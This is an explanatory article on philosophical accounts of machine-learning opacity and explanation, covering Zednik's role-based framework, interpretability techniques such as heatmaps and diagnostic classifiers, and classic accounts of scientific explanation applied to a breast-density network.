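# Explaining, understanding and judging the novelty of machine-learning predictions: philosophical accounts

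## Background: what a prediction is and what can be asked about it

In machine learning, developers write a procedure that adjusts a model until its answers fit a large body of examples, rather than writing the rules for reaching those answers themselves. A *prediction* in this field is the output that a trained model gives for an input, whether or not it concerns the future. A model that labels a photograph of a mole as melanoma makes a prediction, and so does one that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes next year. The *target phenomenon* is the thing in the world that the prediction is about, which in these examples is a disease.

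Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea*, their review of the philosophical literature, that the creators of a rule-based program fully determine its predictions, whereas the creators of a machine-learning model specify only how it will learn to make them. They may therefore be unable to say why their model predicts well. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) gives an example from medicine in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a model called deep patient on the electronic records of more than 700,000 people and tested it on 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, which physicians find hard to predict. It did better than competing models. One of its developers, Joel Dudley, said of such models that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

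### From input to output

Deep patient is a neural network, the kind of model behind most of the philosophical debate. A network consists of simple units in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe a case, such as the brightness of each pixel or the entries in a medical record. The output layer delivers the prediction, and the layers in between are called hidden. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, define a common type of hidden unit. It takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

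s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then outputs max(0, s), which is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Other units use a smooth curve instead of one with a sharp corner at zero, but all of them need a non-linear step. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without that step a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer could.

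A network with one input, x, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand. The first hidden unit has weight 1 and computes max(0, x), and the second has weight −1 and computes max(0, −x). The output unit adds the two results. For x = −3, the first unit receives −3 and outputs 0, the second receives 3 and outputs 3, and the network outputs 3. For x = 5, the first unit outputs 5 and the second outputs 0, so the network outputs 5. For any input, at least one hidden unit outputs 0 and the other outputs the absolute value of x, so the network computes the absolute value of x.

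Pascanu and his co-authors use this pair of units as a building block for larger networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a general result, of which the absolute value is the simplest case, that every continuous function made of straight pieces has a ReLU network that represents it exactly.

Anyone who has followed the arithmetic knows everything about this network that affects its output. They can name each step, work out the output for an input they have not tried, and show that the pattern always holds.

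### How training sets the weights

A person chose the weights in the example, but in practice a training procedure finds them, usually starting from random values. Suppose that the two hidden units already have their weights of 1 and −1, but that the output unit multiplies the first unit's output by 0.2 and the second's by 0.5. A training example pairs the input −3 with the correct answer, 3. The network outputs 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is too low, and the squared error is 2.25. The procedure then calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. For the weight of 0.5, the slope is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9, so raising that weight lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.95 and the output to 2.85. One more round brings the output to 2.985.

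This procedure is called gradient descent. In a deep network, backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one pass, from the output layer back towards the input. The network "learns" in that its weights change this way over many examples.

The first weight in the example has not changed, because the first unit outputs 0 for every negative input, so its weight doesn't affect the error and the slope is zero. If all the training examples are negative numbers, that weight stays at 0.2, and the trained network is nearly perfect on the training examples but outputs 1 when given 5. Developers guard against such failures by testing a model on data they kept out of training. They assume that a model that fits a sufficiently large set of examples will also fit new ones, which Sullivan calls the inductive learning hypothesis. But it is good statistical practice to draw the test data from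 the same distribution as the training data, and a test set of negative numbers would never expose the fault. A high test score therefore supports trust in a model only for cases like those in the test.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) writes that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final values of the weights. To that extent, they do not decide how the model solves its problem. He considers this the great advantage of machine learning, because training often finds subtle solutions that no one would have thought of, but also the reason those solutions are hard to explain.

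### What changes with millions of weights

By Sullivan's count, a network with hundreds of hidden layers can have hundreds of millions of adjustable weights. Today's language models have far more. The arithmetic is the same as in the tiny network. Developers can still read every weight, repeat every calculation exactly, and change any number to see what follows, but they no longer have the short list of cases that they had for the tiny network.

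The tiny network has two cases: for positive x the output is x, and for negative x it is −x. Each case is a linear region, a stretch of inputs over which the network behaves as a plain weighted sum. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a network with N hidden ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ regions, because each region corresponds to one pattern of units being on or off. For 300 units, that limit has 91 digits. Real networks stay below the limit, but the number of regions grows quickly with depth. The absolute value folds the number line at zero, so −3 and 3 become the same input to every later layer. With two inputs, one layer of four units folds the plane into a single quadrant, and a second layer of the same kind folds it again, which cuts the original plane into 16 regions. Pascanu and colleagues present a function that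 a four-layer network computes with 24 hidden units, but that a network with one hidden layer would need at least 137 to represent.

These regions share weights, so changing one weight alters the network's behaviour in many regions at once, and the regions can't be looked up one at a time as separate rules. For a single input, however, one can in principle ignore the inactive units and reduce the network to one weighted sum that holds for that input and its close neighbours. For an image, this sum has one coefficient per pixel. It describes the calculation correctly, but it doesn't explain what the pixels have in common that makes them count, and it may fail for an image that is only slightly different.

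Beisbart and Räz argue that scientists who know all of a network's parameters still do not understand it, because they cannot easily match the activity of its units to features that people recognise in the data. Zednik adds that many networks develop representations of abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to individual weights. A complete list of such a network's weights is the wrong kind of knowledge for explaining what it does.

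### Opacity

The usual word for this predicament is opacity, and most philosophers start from Paul Humphreys's definition. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defends the view that computer simulations raise new philosophical problems. He calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent is then ignorant of even one of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". He also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is *essentially* opaque to an agent whose nature makes it impossible to know all those elements.

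Whether a process is opaque depends on the agent and the time. A device that turned −3 into 3 is opaque to someone who knows only that input and output, but not to the same person a minute later, once they have learned its two weights. More information does not remove essential opacity. Humphreys had in mind simulations whose computations are so fast and so numerous that no person or group could in practice reproduce them. A post on an academic blog, Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), applies the notion to current language models, on the grounds that neither their users nor their engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output.

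Zednik reads the "could not" in essential opacity as a practical limit that depends on an agent's time, money and computing power, so better tools of analysis can shrink the range of what is impossible to know. A remark by Humphreys about simulations fits this reading. He says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists must now solve numerically, the opacity between model and application would disappear.

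The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is a weak point in the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys specifies neither which elements are relevant nor what an agent must know about them, and poses a dilemma. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, they are few enough for scientists to know, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart is discussing simulations, but the dilemma also applies to neural networks. A developer can easily inspect the output of each layer, while a single multiplication out of a hundred million would not be cited to explain a diagnosis.

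There are two proposed repairs. Durán and Formanek, whose proposal Beisbart examines, call a computation opaque if people cannot survey the steps that justify its result. This suits simulations, where people may doubt that the program solved the equations correctly. It suits networks less well, since we can be certain that a trained network's arithmetic is correct and still find its prediction puzzling. Zednik instead counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the system's output or some other element. It may be a weight, a physical state of the hardware or a feature of the environment. Beisbart rejects the general idea that relevance depends on the agent's projects, because opacity would then depend on arbitrary interests. This objection is weaker when someone asks a definite question about a particular prediction, since the question determines which elements would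 answer it. Opacity is best understood here as an agent's lack of knowledge of the elements that would explain a system's behaviour.

Beisbart proposes that opacity is a matter of degree, and that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro also defends degrees of opacity in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, working from Humphreys' distinction. Taken literally, the original definition counts a process as opaque whether people are ignorant of one relevant element or all of them. A graded notion fits practice better, since most methods for analysing networks remove only some of this ignorance.

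### Explaining the model and explaining the world

"Why schizophrenia?" is ambiguous when asked about a deep patient prediction. It can mean "What in this record and in the model's weights produced a high score?" or "Why do people with such histories develop the illness?" Sullivan separates explaining how a model works from using the model to understand a phenomenon, and many disputes about machine learning come from confusing the two.

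Two terms from the philosophy of science help to keep them apart. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), every standard account holds that an explanation has an *explanandum*, which is what needs explaining, an *explanans*, which does the explaining, and a process that connects them. Take the tiny network's output of 3 for the input −3 as the explanandum. The explanans consists of the input, the weights and the rule max(0, s), and the connecting process is a short deduction. Now let x be the difference between today's temperature and the seasonal average. The output then means that today is three degrees away from normal. Why today is three degrees colder is a question about the weather, and the weights contain nothing that helps answer it, not even the fact that x is a temperature difference.

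When someone explains a model, its output is the explanandum, but when a scientist uses the model to explain a disease, the model is part of the explanans, together with whatever evidence connects it to patients. An excellent explanation of the output may be worthless as an explanation of the disease. Suppose that a network assigns a high risk of some disease to people whose records contain many blood tests. The number of tests explains the score but not the disease, since doctors order tests when they already suspect something. A physician can therefore complain that medicine has learned nothing about schizophrenia from a network without contradicting an engineer who can explain every score it gives.

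In computer science, "explanation" has a third use, which Sullivan sets aside, for an account of a model that justifies a decision based on it. A patient who asks why she should accept a diagnosis wants grounds for believing it. The model's record on comparable patients may provide those grounds without explaining the score or the illness.

### Four questions about a prediction

Someone who has a prediction can ask what explains it, whether anyone can understand that explanation, what can be learned from the prediction about the world, and whether it is new. Different philosophers have addressed these questions, mostly separately.

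Zednik (2019) asks what must be explained to whom, since a bank clerk, a loan applicant and a software engineer need different things from the same system. Erasmus and colleagues (2020) ask what it means to explain a network's output and what it means to interpret it. They argue that however complex a network becomes, it remains as explainable as any other phenomenon, although people may find the explanation harder to understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

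Sullivan asks whether scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model they do not fully understand. She argues that they can if enough evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. The question of novelty comes from Ratti's *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?* (2020). He holds that one can judge how new an output is only against the theory of the science that uses it. In genomics, his test case, he finds that machine learning either identifies instances of what biologists already know or produces models that are new in a weak sense.

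## Settling who is asking and what they need to know

Calling a model opaque does not specify what one wants to know about it. Zednik defines a model as opaque to a person who lacks elements they could cite to explain its output, but those elements can be of very different kinds. The same event in a computer can be explained physically by the magnetisation of hardware registers, mathematically by binary strings, and rationally by what a string represents, such as a goal. Zednik regards all these explanations as legitimate and the elements they cite as equally real, but their usefulness depends on the person. An engineer who repairs hardware can act on facts about registers, whereas someone whose bank has refused them a loan cannot. He concludes that there are many black box problems, which differ from person to person.

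### Six roles around one system

Zednik takes his list of people from *Interpretable to Whom?* by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), which defines six roles that people can play around a machine-learning system and applies them to cases ranging from web advertising to bail hearings. In one case, a lender uses a model to estimate whether an applicant will default. In Zednik's version, the model learns from earlier applicants' incomes, ages, addresses and repayment records, then uses a new applicant's details to compute a risk score. The table shows who plays each role and which of Zednik's four questions, explained below, he mainly assigns to them.

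| Role | In the loan example | What this person has to know | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | the teller who enters the applicant's details | that a date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD, and which output to pass on | what |
| Executor | the back-office employee who decides on the loan | that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk | why |
| Decision-subject | the applicant | which factors led to the refusal | why |
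| Data-subject | an earlier applicant whose record is in the training data | which personal information the training data contain | why |
| Examiner | a regulator or lawyer | whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk | why |
| Creator | a software or hardware engineer | which internal variables lead from input to output, and which hardware they run on | how, where |

People who lack this knowledge cannot do their jobs properly. A teller who enters a date as DDMMYYYY when the system expects another format gets a meaningless score. An engineer who doesn't know which variables link birthplace to risk will struggle to remove the link when a lawyer demands it.

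One person can hold several roles. Someone who uses a phone to plan a drive is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor is in medicine, since the doctor decides on treatment options and is responsible for them, but the patient makes the final decision. They also note that people in different roles can have conflicting aims. The loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, and the lender fears that an applicant who knows this will game the system.

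### What, why, how and where

To work out what each role requires, Zednik borrows from David Marr, a vision scientist whose 1982 book set out how to explain any system that processes information. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) summarises Marr's three levels. The top, computational level concerns the problem the system solves and its overall goal. Below it are the level of representation and algorithm, which concerns the steps, and the level of hardware implementation.

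One of Marr's illustrations was a supermarket cash register. It adds up prices (the *what*). Addition is the right operation because of how shops charge (the *why*): the bill should be the same whatever order the customer unpacks the basket in, and an empty basket should cost nothing. The register might add digit by digit, carrying the tens (the *how*), and might do so in cogs or transistors (the *where*). The what and the why both belong to the computational level.

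For the loan system, the answer to a what-question is a function, f, which gives the value of RISK for each combination of INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS. These variables stand for things outside the computer, such as a person's income and their chance of defaulting. Zednik writes f′ for the regularity that connects those things. Answering a why-question means showing that f corresponds to f′. For example, the model gives low earners high RISK scores because low earners among the bank's past customers defaulted more often.

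How-questions are about the states between input and output. A loan model is unlikely to simply add up age and income. Zednik imagines one that sorts applicants into its own categories, one of which roughly matches what people call foolhardy. In his example, the model puts a past victim of a Ponzi scheme in that category, although a bank employee would notice nothing odd. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour would benefit from finding that category. Where-questions matter when the hardware is special or has to be found. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to recover what a self-driving car's computer processed in its last moments, even if the computer no longer runs. People whose data is stored in the cloud may want to know which country's laws apply to the machine that stores it.

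### Why some answers lie outside the machine

Zednik argues that to answer why-questions about a system, people often have to look at the environment in which it learned or now works, rather than inside the "black box". He illustrates this with an old story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. The network sorted the photographs correctly, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

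A complete description of f would specify which pixel values lead to the output "enemy", but not that those pixels show clouds, or that clouds and enemy tanks happened to appear together on the days when the photographer was working. The executor who must decide whether to fire needs these facts about the world and the photographs, and so does a war-crimes investigator afterwards.

A why-question in this sense is still a question about the model. For the network that gives high risk scores to patients with many blood tests, f′ is the link between being tested often and having the disease. Someone who finds this link can explain why the network gives those patients high scores. But f′ may be a mere correlation, and showing that a model follows it doesn't explain why the link exists.

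Zednik finds a similar division in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law in force since May 2018. As he reads it, the law lets people learn which personal data a system uses, and perhaps which factors led to a decision, but not how the software represents the data or calculates the result. He defends this by arguing that people own their personal data and the company owns the data structures. Lawyers dispute whether the regulation grants any right to an explanation.

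### Matching techniques to questions

Zednik next considers which techniques answer which questions. The examples below are early, and researchers have since studied the internal mechanisms of networks in much more detail.

A heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. One way to make a heatmap is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's score for an output, such as the digit 2. It divides that score among the units one layer back, according to their activity and the weights of their connections. In the simplest version, a unit that supplied three quarters of another unit's input receives three quarters of that unit's share. The calculation moves back layer by layer until every pixel has a value.

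Heatmaps answer what-questions, because they describe f in terms of single input elements instead of whole inputs. If a risk score looks too high, the teller should first check the entries most responsible for it. A date of birth in the wrong format is more likely to be the cause than a misspelled surname. Engineers can use the same information to drop pixels that never affect the output, and attackers can use it to find pixels they can alter slightly to change the output.

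A heatmap can also answer a why-question if people can recognise what the marked pixels depict. When the marked pixels in a scanned digit form a 2, Zednik takes the heatmap to show that the network outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2. A heatmap for the tank network would probably show clouds. Both readings assume that the heatmap accurately reflects the model, which has to be tested separately.

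Answering a how-question requires access to the model's internals. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into realistic images. They mapped each unit's activity over the image and compared this map with the areas where a separate program had found trees, doors or tables. They scored each match by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered together. In a network trained on dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, and the tables it matched differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

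A unit may be active wherever trees appear without helping to produce them, so Bau and colleagues switched sets of units off and on and measured how much of each object vanished or appeared. They switched units off by setting their activity to zero, and on by setting it to a fixed high value. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished, perhaps because the network had learned to put them in every conference room. In another test, the researchers took about ten minutes to find 20 units that caused visual flaws, then switched them off. In comparisons of realism with the originals, human raters scored the repaired images at 72.4% and images made with 20 random units switched off at 49.9%.

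Zednik counts units as a feature detector if they respond reliably to a feature, few other units do, and they affect the output. The switching experiments establish the last condition and also give engineers a way to repair the network. If the units ran on dedicated chips, the finding would answer a where-question too. But the finding only partly explains how the network draws a scene. Switching on door units over a wall produced a door that fitted the building's style and size, but switching them on in the sky produced nothing. Later layers can cancel the units' effect, and Bau and colleagues did not yet know how.

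Networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so switching off a small set of them reveals little. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied such networks, which they trained to evaluate arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time. In 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the 5 and the minus sign after it come first but still matter at the end. A network could handle this in two obvious ways. The recursive strategy finishes each bracket before using its result. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total from left to right, and swaps plus and minus inside a bracket that follows a minus sign.

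| After reading | Recursive strategy | Cumulative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| the last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

Both strategies end at −1, so the network's answer is not evidence for one over the other. After the 3, however, a network following the recursive strategy should have −1 stored somewhere in its units, and a network following the cumulative strategy should have 6. Hupkes and colleagues recorded the activity of the network's 15 hidden units after each symbol. They then trained a second model, called a diagnostic classifier, to use that activity to predict the value a strategy requires. They chose a simple linear model so that it would read out a stored value instead of doing complex calculations itself. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, its predictions correlated at 0.95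 with the values for the cumulative strategy and at 0.52 with those for the recursive strategy.

The fit was imperfect. The predicted values changed smoothly where a running total would jump, and they were poor for expressions whose brackets nest towards the right. The result also concerns only gated recurrent units, networks with learned gates that control how much of their earlier state they keep. Zednik introduces the study using simple recurrent networks, which lack these gates, but the experiment showed less clearly that those networks had learned the structure of the expressions.

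A diagnostic classifier can only test strategies that somebody has already thought of. If the network had used a third strategy, poor predictions would have counted against the two candidates without identifying the third. Zednik adds that the method offers no obvious way to intervene, since nobody can switch off a running total as Bau and colleagues switched off trees. It therefore provides weaker evidence about causes, because the classifier may read a value from the units that the network doesn't use.

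### Features that nobody can name

All these techniques work best when people can name what they find. Yet Zednik himself praises machine learning for detecting regularities too subtle for anyone to have thought of, and the pixels marked for those regularities may not resemble anything recognizable. Feature detectors have the same problem. Bau and colleagues asked between five and nine people to describe what each of 512 units in a living-room network responded to. At least half of the descriptions shared a word for only 201 of the units.

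Zednik replies that engineers can fit a simpler model to part of f, such as a weighted sum that holds near one input, or a short set of rules. He admits that these models cover a limited range of inputs and may misrepresent the original. He also points to cognitive science, where many researchers no longer expect each part of a model of the brain to stand for something nameable. They use mathematical methods to reduce the number of dimensions, and can still describe, predict and influence behaviour. Where only specialists can follow such an account, society may have to rely on their word, as courts rely on expert witnesses.

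This answer serves engineers well, since they mainly need to predict and intervene, but it helps the loan applicant less. Zednik defines transparency as knowledge that the agent has, and an applicant who accepts an expert's word still doesn't know the elements that would explain the refusal. A mathematical description also doesn't answer a why-question as he defines it, because the answer must identify a recognisable feature of the environment. If nobody can name that feature, the why-question remains unanswered even when engineers can control the model well.

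### Whether a role fixes what a person needs

The framework assigns questions to roles, but *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* emphasises that Humphreys defines opacity relative to individual agents. Two regulators with the same job can have different background knowledge. Zednik accepts in a note that background knowledge, training and preferences affect which explanations a person can understand, but he leaves these differences aside.

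*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that schemes that classify people by expertise or role treat roles as static and conflate what people know with what they need. Such schemes tend to give tools for inspecting single cases to a model's creators, because creators are experts, although an auditor with less expertise may want the same tools. The paper therefore describes people's knowledge separately from their needs.

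Zednik assigns the why-question to decision-subjects, such as loan applicants. But an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a credit card would lower the score is asking about f, that is, about what the system does. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, lists both why an outcome occurred and what could change it among the questions of affected users. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) used interviews to catalogue what such people want to know about two systems, one that predicts employment and one that monitors health. The catalogue covers each system's data, specifications, context and use. They write that explanations of AI systems rarely address these needs.

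A person's role also does not determine why they lack the knowledge. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in separating systems that a company keeps secret from systems that are too complex for any human to understand. An applicant may face either obstacle. Disclosure removes secrecy but may not make a complex system any easier to understand. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) therefore hold that the best route to transparency varies.

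A defender can answer that the framework is normative and sets out what people must know to play their part, whatever they are curious about. The publication history fits this reading. Zednik's first preprint was subtitled "A General-Purpose Recipe for Explainable Artificial Intelligence", which he later changed to "A Normative Framework". The journal version appeared online in 2019 and in the June 2021 issue of *Philosophy & Technology*. Its abstract adds that answers should allow stakeholders "to perform their roles", a point found only in the main text of the later preprint. It also replaces Marr's name with a general reference to accounts of explanation in cognitive science.

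The defence works for the teller, whose job is narrow, but less well for the applicant, who may want to understand the refusal, contest it or apply again, and who needs different information for each. This objection weakens the assignment of questions to roles more than it weakens the four questions themselves. It is reasonable to use someone's role as a first guess about what they will ask, and then find out what they do ask. *Explanation for Whom?* gives a further reason to start from the question. A developer and a regulator can study the same plot of feature attributions (scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction) and disagree about whether it explains anything, because that depends on which why-question each is asking.

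### Whether people need explanations at all

Some philosophers think the demand for explanation is misplaced. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning for algorithms. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and there may be other ways to achieve those goals. A causal account of a network may not even help. Krishnan compares it to the reply of someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and responds with "an account of how their neurons are firing" (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the same title).

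Zednik's distinctions somewhat weaken this argument. The person who talks about neurons has answered a why-question with facts about how and where. This mismatch between question and answer doesn't show that the question lacks a clear meaning.

Krishnan's point about other means is stronger. An examiner who suspects discrimination can submit pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth and compare the scores, without a heatmap or a look at the weights. In Zednik's terms, the examiner has then learned part of f. But if the model uses home address as a substitute for place of birth, each pair receives equal scores and the test misses that foreign-born applicants still do worse. Comparing average scores would reveal the gap but not its source. In the tank story, photographs of friendly tanks under cloud would have exposed the fault, but someone first had to suspect the weather, and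 a heatmap could have prompted that suspicion. Explanation is often valuable because it shows people which test to run. Krishnan does not claim that the case for giving up the concept is decisive.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a middle position on opacity in medicine. On this view, opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens efforts to ensure that a model generalises and to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

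Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that justification should replace explanation. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves an agent to act, from a normative reason, which shows that the act is right. They argue that an explanation should supply the motivating reason, but common methods do not. When a bank refuses Steve a loan, such a method fits a simple weighted sum to the model after the fact, which might show that a higher income would have changed the outcome. The weights would be different for another applicant, Stacey. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. They would instead ask whether the distribution of the expected benefits and harms of using the system is ethically acceptable. If it is, and the system is reliable, then in their view people can trust it without an explanation.

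In their examples, trust does not require understanding, and understanding can reduce trust. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. An appeal court checks a trial judge's decision for legal errors and sound reasons, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. Babic and colleagues also imagine a transparent and otherwise fair method for allocating donor organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car, which anyone who understood the method would trust less. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on transparency.

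These arguments succeed for someone who wants to know whether to accept a decision. Steve may care more about whether the refusal was right than about what happened in the network. But the sports-car example also supports the other side. People stop trusting that method because they can see how it works. If it had been opaque, they might have kept trusting it, unless an auditor had thought to compare patients by the cars they drive.

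Justification can also hide the fault an examiner is looking for. Suppose Steve's income is low enough to justify a refusal, but the model refused him because of where he was born. The bank can give a good normative reason for the refusal even though it was discriminatory. Babic and colleagues could reply that an unfair pattern would show up across many applicants, and often it would. But the examiner and the engineer need to know what produced Steve's score to find out whether he was treated unfairly and, if so, to correct the model.

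## Explaining a prediction with the standard models of scientific explanation

Erasmus and colleagues think that the output of a large neural network can be explained, and that the many researchers who assume otherwise confuse having an explanation with understanding it. To show that explanations are already available, they apply four established accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network that grades mammograms. Philosophers call these accounts "models", but "account" avoids confusion with machine-learning models.

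### The breast-density network

Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours on a mammogram, so radiologists grade breast density as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained a network to assign the same grades. It is a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. In the first 17 layers, each unit computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for each grade, and the system picks the most probable one.

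*Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. The researchers trained a network on 41,479 of the mammograms and tested it on 8,677 others, taking the radiologist's original density grade as the correct answer. The network matched that grade in 77% of the test cases. It matched in 87% when the researchers counted only whether a mammogram fell in the two lower or the two upper categories, so more than two fifths of the mismatches were between the two lower categories or between the two upper ones.

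In clinical use at the hospital, agreement rose to 90% on four categories and 94% on two. But the radiologists did not judge independently, because they saw the network's rating when they opened a scan and then accepted or rejected it, according to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*. In a fairer comparison, five radiologists graded 500 test mammograms without seeing the rating. The researchers measured the network's agreement with the five radiologists' consensus using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.78, compared with 0.67 in the main test and 0.85 in the clinic.

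Agreement with radiologists does not guarantee that a grade is right. The Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* reports that radiologists accepted 10,149 of the network's 10,763 ratings on the two-category scale. Constance Lehman, who led the study, pointed out that the network was not necessarily wrong about the rest, because grading by eye is subjective.

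### Four accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the *deductive-nomological* account in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the account requires that the explanandum (what is to be explained) follow logically from the explanans (what explains it). The explanans must be true and include at least one law of nature without which the deduction would fail. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure helps explain why a particular heated gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" does not explain why a member is bald, even if it is true, because it is not a law.

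The tiny network's output for x = −3 has an explanation of this kind:

1. For every input x, the first hidden unit outputs max(0, x).
2. For every input x, the second hidden unit outputs max(0, −x).
3. The output unit adds these two numbers.
4. The input is −3.
5. From 1 and 4, the first hidden unit outputs max(0, −3) = 0.
6. From 2 and 4, the second hidden unit outputs max(0, 3) = 3.
7. From 3, 5 and 6, the network outputs 0 + 3 = 3.

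The first three premises act as laws, and the fourth describes the particular case. For a network that computes the same function, Erasmus and colleagues use a single law, h(x) = |x|, so the deduction takes one step: |−3| = 3.

For the breast-density network, the premises are every weight and connection, the pixel values of the scan, and the rule for choosing the most probable category. The conclusion is the grade. Erasmus and colleagues also list the output value among the premises. This seems to be a mistake, because an argument can't explain the output if the output is one of its premises.

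None of these premises is a law of nature, since they hold for one network and would stop holding if someone retrained it. Erasmus and colleagues call them law-like, and there is a case for this because the premises support claims about what would have happened with a different input. If the input had been −4, the output would have been 4, whereas joining the school board would not have made anyone lose their hair. Biology also relies on generalisations that have exceptions or hold only in a narrow range of cases, and philosophers disagree about whether to call those laws.

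Hempel added the *inductive-statistical* account for events that laws make only probable. If penicillin usually cures a streptococcus infection, and Jones took it and recovered, the drug explains the recovery because it made recovery likely. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain why the network is accurate, rather than why it gave a particular grade. Details of the training process serve as the statistical laws and the mammograms as the particular facts, which together are supposed to make close agreement with radiologists probable.

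But nobody has yet established a law that makes this accuracy probable. Deep networks often do well on new data. This is puzzling for a network like this one, which has hundreds of times more weights than training images and might be expected to fit those images but fail on new ones. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, finds promising approaches to this puzzle but no satisfactory answer. Erasmus and colleagues do call their examples explanation-sketches, Hempel's term for outlines that still need filling in, and in this case the missing part is the law.

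On Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account, an explanation shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. It cites causal processes, such as a sound wave moving through air, and causal interactions, in which processes meet and change each other. For example, the meeting of two sound waves of opposite phase explains why noise-cancelling headphones are quiet. Erasmus and colleagues count the input of the scan and the operations of each layer of the network as processes, and the signals between units as interactions. Salmon's definition of a causal process requires continuity in space and time, so it fits currents in a chip more easily than layers in a program.

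On the *new mechanist* account, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, without gaps, from a starting condition to a final one. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, from the binding of messenger RNA to a ribosome to the release of the finished protein. In the network, the entities are units and layers, the activities are the signals they send, and the process runs from a scan to a grade. Mechanists stop at the level that a field treats as unproblematic, so Erasmus and colleagues see no need to describe the circuits beneath the units unless some feature of the grading turns out to depend on the hardware.

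### Why complexity does not destroy an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues then defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that adding complexity to an explanation can make it harder to follow or less satisfying but does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They argue for this separately for each account of explanation.

In a deductive explanation, we can replace a law with several laws that together entail it. For example, premises 1 to 3 entail that the tiny network outputs |x|, so they can replace that law. The deduction becomes longer but stays valid, and the same is true of a deduction with millions of premises. Similarly, we can explain why a steel ball rolled towards a magnet by saying that magnets attract steel, or we can add the distance, the friction and the laws of motion.

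The causal and mechanist cases are similar. If researchers discover further processes or parts behind a phenomenon, their account becomes more detailed or complicated, but it still describes causes or a mechanism. Some philosophers doubt that mechanisms can explain systems whose parts interact too closely to describe separately. Erasmus and colleagues reply that this doubt does not apply to neural networks, because one can describe them unit by unit.

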